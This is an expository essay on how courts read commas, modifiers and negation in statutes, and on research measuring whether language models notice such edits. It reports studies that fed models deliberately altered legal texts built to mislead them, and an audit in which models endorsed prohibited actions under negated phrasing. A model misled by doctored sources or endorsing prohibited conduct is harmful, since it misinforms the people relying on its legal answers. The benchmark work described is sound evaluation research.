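Courts also apply the exception unevenly. Michigan law lets people sue a government agency over the negligent driving of a motor vehicle if the agency is its "owner, as defined in" the state's vehicle code. In *Stanton v. City of Battle Creek* (2002), a case about a forklift, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the code defined only "owner" for this purpose, and it used a dictionary to define "motor vehicle". The court relied on the last-antecedent rule and did not mention the comma before "as defined in".

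The Texas Supreme Court paid much closer attention to commas in *Sullivan v. Abraham* (2016). Under the statute in that case, a party who gets a lawsuit dismissed receives "court costs, reasonable attorney's fees, and other expenses incurred in defending" the suit "as justice and equity may require". If the last phrase covers attorney's fees, a judge can award less than a reasonable fee for the sake of fairness. The court held that it covers only the other expenses.

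The court first argued that a comma before "as justice and equity may require" would have shown that the phrase applied to the whole series, and the legislature had not put one there. The court also gave some weight to the serial (or Oxford) comma before "and", because Sullivan had argued that it set the other expenses apart from the fees.

In Adams Drafting's *The Texas Supreme Court Doesn't Know from Commas*, Kenneth Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, rejects both arguments. He points out that "as justice and equity may require" modifies the verb "award", which comes much earlier in the sentence, so a comma would be appropriate even if the statute mentioned only "other expenses" and had no list. In his Twitter poll on a version like that, a third of voters preferred it with the comma. If people use a comma there when the phrase has only one item to modify, the comma is poor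 evidence that the phrase applies to several. The serial comma separates the items in a list and has no bearing on which items a later modifier applies to.

Adams has the better argument about English, but the court's reading is more defensible than his title suggests. The judges called the serial comma "not definitive" and also relied on the word "other". The result is sensible too. The word "reasonable" already limits the attorney's fees, so a second limit is less necessary. Since the decision, Texas drafters have known how the state's highest court is likely to read a missing comma.

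The court used the same test in a later dispute over a construction contract between a railway and Polyco. The contract's list of improvements ended with "other items" that the two had agreed on in writing, and the court thought the lack of a comma favoured applying the writing requirement to those items alone. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Supreme Court Misunderstands Aspects of Syntactic Ambiguity* again rejects the comma test, though Adams thinks the court probably reached the right result. A test that checked only the verdict could not distinguish his reasoning from the court's.

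Suppose a tester adds a comma before "as justice and equity may require". This is a should-change edit under the court's reasoning, but it changes nothing under Adams's. A pair of commas would be a clearer signal, as in "throw a party, or engage in any other activity, that damages the house". Kimble, Adams, and Scalia and Garner all accept that those commas make the damage condition apply to the party too.

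### Do readers agree with each other, and with the courts?

In 1950 the law professor Karl Llewellyn argued that for almost every canon, another supports the opposite result. Critics have since argued that judges reach their decisions on other grounds and cite canons only to justify them. Martínez tested both ideas in an experiment whose main analyses he registered in advance.

Martínez took 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one interpretive tool to another. In 140 of them, the judge chose between two competing canons. These disputes covered seven pairs of canons, with ten disputes favoring each canon in a pair. The other 40 depended on dictionaries, precedent or the judge's own reading. Martínez reduced each dispute to a short legal text and a yes-or-no question. For example, one law forbade people to let any "horse, mule, cattle,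 hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land, and participants had to decide whether it covered a turkey.

The final sample had 2,373 lawyers, recruited mostly by email, and 4,533 non-lawyers from an online panel broadly representative of the United States. It excluded people who failed either of two comprehension checks. Each participant answered eight questions, so each dispute had on average about 105 lawyers and 200 non-lawyers. Participants also rated their confidence and predicted how others would answer.

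On average, 77.3% of lawyers and 74.7% of lay readers chose the more popular answer. With only two answers available, the lowest possible figure is 50%, so these averages are about halfway between an even split and unanimity. At least two thirds of the lawyers agreed in 132 disputes, but in about 30 the majority was below 60%. Participants were still confident in their own answers, with lawyers averaging 89.4% confidence and lay readers 86.5%.

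The courts sided with the majority of lawyers in 143 disputes and with the majority of lay readers in 139, or roughly four times in five. Martínez concludes that judges mostly sincerely try to find the plain meaning, since judges who chose canons to suit their politics should match readers only about half the time. As a further check, he had GPT-4.1 rate the outcomes from 1 (very conservative) to 5 (very liberal). The average was 2.89 for both Democratic and Republican judges.

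That is good evidence against the strongest form of Llewellyn's claim. It is weaker evidence about disputes in general, because Martínez selected cases in which the judge had called the meaning plain. He acknowledges that readers might agree much less about texts that courts have found ambiguous.

Agreement also varied between canons. When courts gave "may" and "shall" their usual meanings, 94% of lawyers and 82% of lay readers agreed with them. When courts applied the last-antecedent rule, most lawyers agreed but only 43% of lay readers did. Lay readers were most divided over disputes in which courts had followed the punctuation. On average, 64.4% of them chose the more popular reading in those disputes, the lowest share of all sixteen categories.

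Most lawyers and most lay readers favoured the same answer in 146 disputes and different answers in 34. They differed most when a court had read "may" as an obligation or "shall" as a choice, disagreeing in six out of ten such disputes. Lawyers correctly predicted whether most lay readers would share their answer only 56% of the time, compared with 78% when they made the same prediction about other lawyers. A judge who relies on introspection to find the "ordinary" meaning may therefore find the one lawyers favour instead.

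Martínez's experiment did not let people answer that a text was unclear. Two thirds of Kimble's colleagues chose that answer when they could, so some of the agreement Martínez found may come from readers who saw both meanings and had to pick one.

### How did models do on the same disputes?

Martínez also put the 180 questions to seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o3. GPT-4 matched the majority of lay readers in 140 disputes, one more than the courts did, and o3 matched the majority of lawyers in 140, three fewer than the courts did. He later added Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with similar results. Any two of the models he compared gave the same answer in more than 70% of disputes. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

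The models might have done well because they had seen these cases in training. To check for this contamination, Martínez asked two of them to name the case behind each question. GPT-4 correctly named 5% and GPT-4o about 11%, and excluding those cases changed the results little. In many disputes over the last-antecedent rule, the model's answer also matched that of most readers rather than the court's, which would be unlikely if it were repeating the holding. Simple recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a model can learn from commentary on a dispute without being able to name the case.

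The models' answers varied far less than people's did. Martínez asked Gemini 2.0 Flash each question 100 times at each of nine temperatures. Even at the highest temperature, it gave its usual answer 95.7% of the time. At every temperature, its proportion of "yes" answers differed from that of lay readers by more than 30 percentage points on average. Judge Newsom's ten repetitions in *Deleon* were therefore a weak test of whether people would agree about "physically restrained".

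Asking a model directly what percentage of people would answer "yes" worked better. Its estimates for lay readers were off by an average of 16.7 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for lawyers who made the same prediction. The model's estimates improved further when the prompt included examples of how people had answered similar questions.

Martínez never changed the wording of the legal texts, which is the study's main limitation as evidence about decisive differences. A model could give the popular answer about Facebook's texting system based on a general sense of what a robocall law is for, and give the same answer with the comma removed. Martínez suggests that future studies alter the inputs to find out which features of a text lead a model to one canon over another.

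### Is the court's answer the right answer?

A tester needs a gold label for each question, meaning the answer counted as correct. Using the court's holding, the obvious choice, would count the majority answer among lawyers as wrong in 37 of Martínez's 180 disputes, and the majority answer among lay readers as wrong in 41.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the test measures. If it measures knowledge of how a Texas court must now apply the Texas fee statute, *Sullivan* gives the correct answer, even if its account of commas is poor. If it measures understanding of what the words mean to ordinary readers, the holding is one piece of evidence, and a survey may be a better one. A court may also have had evidence that the model lacked, like the French contract in the dispute between Rogers and Aliant.

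A court normally rules on only one of the two texts in a minimal pair. In *Sullivan*, the court decided what the Texas statute means without the comma. Its reasoning included a remark about what a comma would have shown, but no party's case depended on the punctuated version. The gold label for the edited text is therefore usually a prediction, even when the label for the original is a binding decision.

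Some texts have no single correct reading. If lawyers split 55 to 45 on a text, a model's choice between the two readings does not clearly show either skill or error. Given only the text, the best answer may be that both readings are possible. It is fair to expect a definite answer once the prompt includes information that would decide between them, such as the law's purpose or which party drafted the contract.

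## Do models register punctuation, modifiers and negation, and know the rules that go with them?

A model receives a comma as a token, but the comma may have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers test for an effect by adding or removing the comma and measuring how the model's predictions for the following words change.

### How much does a comma change a prediction?

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

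S(w | C) = −log₂ p(w | C)

Here w is the word and C is the text before it. Surprisal rises by 1 bit each time the probability halves. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one sixteenth has a surprisal of 4 bits.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, measured surprisal in sentences like these:

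- As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm.
- As the ship crossed, the waters remained blue and calm.

Without the comma, most readers first take "the waters" to be what the ship crossed, and then stumble on "remained". The comma rules out that reading, so "remained" should have a lower surprisal when the comma is there. The test also included both sentences with "drifted" in place of "crossed". "Drifted" can't take "the waters" as its object, so the comma should make less difference. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the model simply finds any verb more likely after a comma. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, scored near the maximum on a group of five sets of sentences, two of which depended on this comma.

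Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had the smallest version of GPT-2 finish such sentences, 100 times for each of 20 openings, such as "Even though the band left the party". The last noun became the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on", in only about 3% of the completions, but in nearly all of them when a comma followed the first verb ("left"). When the opening had no comma but included the next verb, about a quarter of the completions were muddled, such as "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned."

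So even small, old models used a comma that marks the end of a clause, and later models, which learn from far more text, very probably do too. How strongly they respond is less clear. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that in one kind of misleading sentence, GPT-2's surprisal at the words that reveal the right reading is about 4 bits higher than in a clear version, meaning it gives those words about one-sixteenth the probability. But *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that surprisal predicts only a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay that such sentences cause in human readers.

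These tests are also easier than the legal ones because the word "remained" shows which reading is right, and the researcher can measure surprisal there. In Maine's overtime law, no later word shows whether "distribution" is a separate activity, so a tester has to ask the model what the law means.

Punctuation can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to meaning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% with an exclamation mark, 49% with a comma and 35% with a question mark. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, on a different set of questions, scored between 79% and 81% with every character except the question mark, with which it scored 65%. If a small model changes its verdict after a tester adds a comma to a statute, the change may likewise have nothing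 to do with the comma's meaning.

### Which noun does a modifier describe?

In "the agent of the insurer who signed the form", either the agent or the insurer may have signed. Linguists call it low attachment when "who signed the form" describes the nearer noun, "insurer", and high attachment when it describes the earlier one, "agent". The last-antecedent rule is in effect a legal preference for low attachment.

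Ordinary speakers don't all share that preference. *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that it varies between languages, and that German and Portuguese speakers show both tendencies. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025) examines how far knowledge of the world overrides grammar in such sentences. It also varies the order of the possible answers, because a model that tends to pick the first option could otherwise appear to prefer one grammatical reading.

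Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, separated plausibility from grammar. They gave people and models sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked whether the man hunted the deer. The sentence doesn't say so, and they counted "yes" as wrong. They then changed one feature at a time:

- They moved "the deer ran into the woods" to the front, which removes the misleading word order.
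- They replaced the deer with a child, whom the man is unlikely to hunt.
- They used verbs such as "washed", which make sense without an object.

People answered only 37% of these questions correctly, though they saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to reply. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%, and Gemma-2-27B averaged 74%. The versions that were easier for people were also easier for many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. The scoring is a little harsh, since a man hunting near a deer may well be hunting it. It is easier to defend for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", because "washed" without an object means that the boy washed himself.

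All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Amouyal and colleagues never added the comma that would have made the sentences clear. Their result still points to a risk that, when one reading of a list in a statute seems much more sensible than the other, a model will choose it whatever the punctuation. Judges do this too, but they can explain why the sensible reading should prevail over the comma.

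### "And", "or" and "every"

*OrLog* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B on searches that combined several conditions. The models either did all the reasoning themselves or left the logic to a separate program. The program made almost no difference when the conditions were joined by "and", helped slightly when one was negated, and helped most when they were joined by "or". Without the program, the models tended to reject an item in an "or" search because it met only one condition. A model that made this error would reject an applicant who has a licence but no degree, under a rule that asks for "a degree or a licence".

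*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to whole sentences, adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. A sentence like "There is no bathroom here, or it is upstairs" makes sense, but with "and" it contradicts itself. Models preferred "or" to "and" at about the rate expected by chance. When the sentence began with "either", they preferred "or" almost every time. They even favoured "either" in sentences where it did not fit, which suggests that they were responding to the familiar pair "either ... or" more than to the logic.

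Word order also affects models. "France or Spain" means the same as "Spain or France", but *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that models' handling of repeated options depended strongly on their order. The paper traced this to attention heads, small units within the attention step, that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. Swapping two items in a statutory list usually should not change a model's answer, so testers should look for this weakness.

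Words such as "every" and "all" raise a similar problem of scope (how much of the sentence a word governs). "All tenants may not keep dogs" can mean that no tenant may keep a dog, or only that some may not. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) compares how models and language learners interpret sentences with ambiguous scope. For a legal test, it would be more useful to compare an ambiguous sentence with one that has only one reading, such as "No tenant may keep dogs".

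Better logic would not be enough for every legal list, since in *Pulsifer* grammar allowed both readings of "and".

### Negation

The evidence suggests that models register "not", which should be easier to notice than a comma, but often give the wrong answer anyway.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One pair might be "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each sentence, the study compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible next words, such as "frog" and "mammal".

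The table gives percentages. The third column shows how often the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction, even if the wrong word was still more likely. For the last column, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers, starting from whichever layer gave the best result.

| Model | Correct without negation | Correct with negation | Moved in the right direction | Correct with negation, later attention blocked |
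|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Suppose a model gives "frog" fifty times the probability of "mammal" without the negation, and twice the probability with it. The word "not" has had a large effect, but the model still answers "frog". The last column suggests that this happens because some attention heads in the later layers promote words that often appear near "amphibian", and they can outweigh the parts of the model that have handled the negation correctly. The models had to answer with the next word, so the experiment does not show how they would do if they could reason first.

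In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on full questions, including some about pictures. They built 105,048 question pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and used about half of them for the final evaluation. They counted only cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly. Eight models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of those cases. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60.3% of the time.

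Those figures probably overstate the danger for legal texts. Few people want to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may reasonably treat the "not" in that question as a mistake. A model has less reason to do that with a statute, where "not" is rarely a mistake.

More worryingly, they also found that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer after the negation. A model may be very confident about a well-known statute, so if a tester alters a word, the model may keep answering as if the text were unchanged.

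Yoon and colleagues also measured how much of one attention head's attention in Gemma 3 12B went to the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". With the negation, this share fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation successfully, and from 38% to 17% when the model failed. The negation had an effect in the failures too, but it was too weak.

Training can strengthen the effect. Yoon and colleagues used one of their six sets of questions to teach the same model to make a larger correction when it was more confident. On the other five, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised the share about as much, but the model then relied on a few stock replies. Training a model to react to altered statutes could likewise improve its score by teaching it stock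 replies.

The form of a negation also affects how models respond. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy for negation with a prefix ("unlikely") and with the word "not" ("not likely"). It also cites an audit of ethical decisions by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. Contracts often contain compound negations, such as "consent shall not be unreasonably withheld".

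### Can models recognise a canon?

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on 162 legal tasks, a few of which involved recognising the interpretive tools of textualism. Those models are long out of date.

A newer test, in Ringe's *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), uses sentences from 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. German lawyers traditionally distinguish four kinds of interpretive argument. Grammatical arguments rely on the meaning of the words, systematic ones on the surrounding law, historical ones on what the legislature intended, and teleological ones on the purpose of the rule. Ringe labelled the sentences and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3 which kinds of argument each sentence contained.

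Ringe scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of sentences the model flagged that contain the argument) and recall (the share of sentences containing the argument that the model flagged).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 30 of 120 sentences contain a grammatical argument, and a model flags 40 sentences, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 60% (24 of 40), its recall is 80% (24 of 30) and its F1 is about 69 out of 100. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that flagged nothing would classify 90 of the 120 sentences correctly but have an F1 of zero.

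Across the four models and two sets of prompts, F1 averaged 82.9 for grammatical arguments, 70.9 for teleological, 70.2 for historical and 58.4 for systematic. A quarter of the examples for each kind were positive, so a model that flagged every sentence would score 40, which makes the result for systematic arguments weaker than it may look.

The mistakes often came from relying on surface cues. Models tended to identify a grammatical argument wherever the word "Wortlaut" (wording) appeared, and a systematic one wherever the court cited another provision. They also missed systematic arguments that didn't cite another provision. One doctoral student in law assigned all the labels, and the test sets were small, so the exact scores are uncertain.

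This weakness matters because courts often use the surrounding text to help decide cases that seem to be about a modifier or a single word, as in *Lockhart* and *Pulsifer*.

### Why a model can know all this and still miss the difference

Ringe's models received the court's argument and only had to classify it. A model given a statute and some facts has to identify the relevant canons, choose between any that conflict, and apply the one it chooses.

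Registering the comma doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. Suppose a model puts the chance that Oakhurst wins at 95% with the comma and 70% without it. The comma changes the model's estimate, but the most likely verdict is "Oakhurst" both times. The model would pass a test of surprisal, but the drivers would still lose their overtime under its verdict on the version without the comma.

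## Does a model's verdict change when the rule or the material facts change?

It makes sense to check whether models respond to large edits before testing small ones, such as a comma. If a model still finds for the same party after "must" becomes "must not", we have little reason to expect it to respond to punctuation.

### Deleting, swapping and reversing a rule

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested edits of this size on 20 sets of rules, including European data-protection law, laws against money laundering and the policies of platforms such as Reddit and GitHub. They used up to 200 scenarios for each set, and in most sets half the scenarios broke the rule. Each prompt contained a rule and a scenario, and the model had to answer "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

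They then left the scenario alone and edited the rule in one of three ways:

- They deleted it, leaving a blank.
- They swapped it for a rule from another set, so that a scenario about patient records might appear with a rule about cryptocurrency.
- They negated it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". Rules without either word sat out this part of the test.

Rule sensitivity is how often a model's verdict changes when a tester alters the rule and leaves the facts alone:

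rule sensitivity = number of cases in which V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′) / number of cases

Here d is the scenario, R is the original rule, R′ is the edited rule and V is the model's verdict. The measure doesn't require working out the correct verdict under the edited rule, which makes it easier to apply but harder to interpret.

The table shows the results in percentages. The last four columns give the share of verdicts that changed.

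| Model | Accuracy with the original rule | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The first four are general-purpose models. Their verdicts were right about nine times in ten but rarely changed when the rule did. Llama-Guard is a filter trained to sort messages into 14 fixed categories of unsafe content. Sadhu and colleagues put a legal rule where one of those categories normally goes, and the filter returned "compliant" almost every time. This shows that a safety filter can fail badly at a job it was not built for, but it is weak evidence about other models.

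All five are open-weight models, four of them are small, and none is close to the best models of 2026.

### How often should the verdicts have changed?

Sadhu and colleagues compared their results with a chance rate. Suppose a model answers "compliant" in a share p of cases before the edit and in a share q after it. If its two verdicts on a case had nothing to do with each other, they would differ at the rate

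p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term covers cases that go from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and the second covers those that go the other way. For the four general models, the chance rate is 48% to 50%, far above the 7% to 9% of verdicts that changed. For Llama-Guard, p is 0.985 and q is 0.996, so the chance rate is only 1.9%, close to the observed 1.3%. The formula helps identify a model that seldom changes its verdict because it almost always gives the same one.

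However, scoring below the chance rate is not a fault in itself. The scenario is the same both times, so any model whose verdict depends on the facts will often reach the same verdict again, as would a good judge. Comparing the results with how often the verdict ought to change would be more informative, but Sadhu and colleagues did not establish that rate.

When the rule was deleted, the prompt still asked whether the scenario complied "with the stated rule", a question with no good answer. A swapped rule often had nothing to do with the scenario, and neither of the two permitted answers covered that case.

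Negation is the most informative of the three edits, because nearly every verdict should change when the negated duty is the one at issue. If a rule says that a company must encrypt its records, and the edited rule says that it must not, a company that encrypts them now violates the rule and one that doesn't now complies. When the rule was negated, the general models changed between 6% and 13.5% of their verdicts.

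Two features of the test may have lowered that figure. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words, so it may have left out the negated "must" in longer rules. A law that forbids encryption is also so strange that a model could read the "not" as a mistake, as it might in a question about what is not the capital of Spain.

Models could also answer many of the cases from the facts alone. With no rule in the prompt, the four general models still matched the original labels in 87.5% to 91.6% of cases, and two of them did slightly better than they had with the rule. For example, a model can recognize that a clinic selling its patients' records is likely a violation without being given the relevant provision. These results therefore can't show that a model would ignore a rule it needed to reach the right answer.

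### What happened when the rule was needed?

To address this objection, Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases in which a model's verdict was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in these cases, compared with 8% to 12% overall. Llama-Guard had 49 such cases, and swapping the rule changed its verdict in all of them.

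The researchers conclude that models track a rule closely when the answer depends on it. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they selected cases in which the verdict changed when the correct rule was removed, and swapping in a different rule removes the correct one too. This selection also raises the chance rate, to between 67% and 72% for the general models and to 100% for Llama-Guard. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its chance rate, at 78% against 67%.

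The general models again did worse on negation. In the same hand-picked cases, where the rule had made the difference between a right and a wrong answer, negating it changed only 33% to 52% of their verdicts. These percentages are rough because each model had only 31 to 53 cases with a "must" or "shall" to negate.

Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict more often on two other collections. On *LEGALBENCH* tasks about tax law and privacy policies, 25.5% of its verdicts changed, but its accuracy was 49.7%, no better than guessing, so some of the changes may be noise. On ContractNLI, which tests whether a confidentiality agreement supports or contradicts a statement, 31.8% changed and accuracy was 78.6%. This is better evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't show sensitivity to a contract's wording, because Sadhu and colleagues left the contract alone and treated the statement as the rule, which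 in effect changed the question.

As a possible remedy, Sadhu and colleagues had models quote the relevant clause before answering, using the cases in which none of the edits had changed Llama-3.3-70B's verdict. The new prompt made no significant difference to the accuracy of four models and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.8 percentage points. But the two general Llama models were already right in about 92% of these cases, so they had little room to improve. The new prompt also supplied the whole rule instead of the first 300 characters, so the results don't isolate the effect of quoting. Accuracy was also the wrong measure, because it had been high even without any rule. A better test would have been to edit the rules again under the new prompt and see whether more verdicts changed.

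They also searched the four general models' internal numbers for a pattern that separates compliant cases from non-compliant ones, and measured how much each edit changed it. The average change was 13% to 23% of the pattern's usual strength, and negation had the smallest effect in every model. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with simpler sentences, where "not" registered but too weakly to change the answer. Sadhu and colleagues point out that a model could still hold information about the rule elsewhere.

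### Does naming a rule mean relying on it?

A model's explanation usually names a rule as the basis for its verdict, so a reader may assume that the verdict depends on the rule. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, with about thirty cases for each comparison. For example, they gave the models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life, had been violated. They then asked the same question about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

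The prompt told the models to name the correct authority, and they did so in 67% to 100% of their answers across four sets of tasks. In the comparison between Articles 8 and 3, their verdicts changed in 31% to 59% of cases. Rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models that took that test, so some of the changes between the two articles were due to instability.

An unchanged verdict can be correct here, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu, Arora and Seth therefore also looked at pairs of questions with different correct answers, including twelve pairs about confidentiality agreements. A model that answered every question correctly would change its verdict in all twelve, but each of the six models they tested did so in only six to eight. That is poor, though twelve pairs are very few, and as in the ContractNLI test above, the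 edit changed the question and not the contract.

In another test, Sadhu, Arora and Seth replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in excerpts from American court decisions. The models had to choose which of five statements described the precedent's holding. At most 22% of their choices changed. The researchers present this as the lowest sensitivity they found, but concede that the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the holding. If it is, replacing the name should not change the answer, and the models were right to keep theirs.

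### Altered legal texts

Edits have a much larger effect when questions are hard to answer without the text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for instance by repealing, correcting or extending it. Seven models answered the questions without the two acts, with the true texts, and with versions a model had rewritten to make a wrong answer look right.

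In one question, the models had to say which fishing rules applied to saithe and to herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the catch limits for saithe but left herring under an older regulation. The altered version added the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, applied it to "all fishing voyages" completed after its publication, and made it replace "all temporary arrangements". It also moved the provisions on herring. Anyone who trusted this text would conclude that the new regulation covered both fish.

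The table gives the percentage of correct answers, judged by the true texts.

| Model | No text | True text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

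Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. With the altered texts, six of the seven models scored lower. Molfetta and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to see whether models would reject a false source, and their prompt warned that the texts might contain misleading details.

The same result is partly good news about models' ability to notice decisive differences, because a model that ignored the acts in its prompt could not have lost between 36 and 84 points when their wording changed. The models that did best with the true texts also tended to lose the most, as one would expect if they were relying on the prompt. GPT-OSS 20B scored only 36% even when just a fifth of the passages had been altered.

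These results look very different from those in *Verdict Without the Rule*, probably mainly because the questions were different. People can often guess whether a company has behaved badly without reading the rule, but hardly anyone can guess which regulation governed herring in December 1983. The edits also had different aims, since Molfetta and colleagues designed theirs to support a different answer, while Sadhu and colleagues applied the same three operations to every rule and hoped the answer would depend on the rule.

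The altered acts were still far from minimal pairs. One edit raised the amount at which the European Commission had to inform the Council from 2,800 million to 2,900 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro). That edit might have made a good minimal pair by itself, but the same version also contained invented passages. The altered versions averaged 0.68 in similarity to the originals, where 1 means an identical sequence of text. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish cases where a model chose the answer that the altered text supported from cases where the muddled text led it to another wrong answer.

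### Real amendments

Legislatures often amend statutes, so testers can compare two real versions of the same section. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 open-weight models the facts of disputes that Thai courts had decided, along with the sections the courts had relied on. The models answered once with the sections as they stood when the court ruled, and once with the current versions.

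In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law's list of relatives who could inherit did not include sisters. A 2015 amendment added siblings. The same model correctly answered that the sister was not entitled to the money when it was given the old section, and that she was when it was given the amended one.

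Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on a scale that Thai bar examiners use, which covers the reasoning as well as the verdict. They compared each answer with the court's, so a model that correctly follows an amended rule loses points. Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided the 759 cases with amended sections into two groups:

- In 428 cases, the amendment changed the rule at issue. A section of the Bankruptcy Act, for example, once protected good-faith buyers from two other sections, and an amendment narrowed the protection to one of them. The current text lowered the average score in this group by 0.45 points.
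- In 331 cases, the amendment changed only the wording. The law on divorce used to divide property equally between "the man and the woman", for example, and now divides it between the spouses. The current text made no difference to the average score.

This test included both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, and on average the models responded only to the first kind. Stronger models responded more. Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B each lost 0.45 points across all the amended cases, while none of the four smallest models lost more than 0.19.

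The size of the amendment might explain some of this, since a legislature that changes a rule usually rewrites more of the text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked by measuring the distance between each old text a and new text b:

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

T(a) is the set of all three-character sequences in a, so "cats" gives "cat" and "ats". The fraction divides the number of sequences the two texts share by the number that appear in either. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts that share no sequences have a distance of 1.

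Changes of wording barely lowered the score, whether they were small or large. Changes of rule lowered it by 0.54 points when the distance was above the median for all the amendments and by 0.21 when it was below. The models therefore also responded to relatively small changes of rule, though less strongly.

Even those amendments mostly change much more text than adding a comma does. The median distance for a change of rule was 0.34. Adding a comma after "shipment" in "packing for shipment or distribution" gives a distance of 0.14 if we compare only those five words, and it would be close to zero if we compared the whole of Maine's exemption.

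The scores also don't show how seldom the verdicts changed. Across all the amended cases, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time with the old text and 57.6% with the current one. Even if the whole drop came from cases in which the rule had changed, agreement in those cases would have fallen by only about three points. Most of the loss in score came from weaker reasoning in answers that still reached the court's verdict. The new rule may often have led to the same outcome, or the models may often have failed to apply it when it led to a different one. Determining which would require working out the correct answer under the current text, because the court's decision only gives the answer under the old one.

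### Reading the text or remembering the law?

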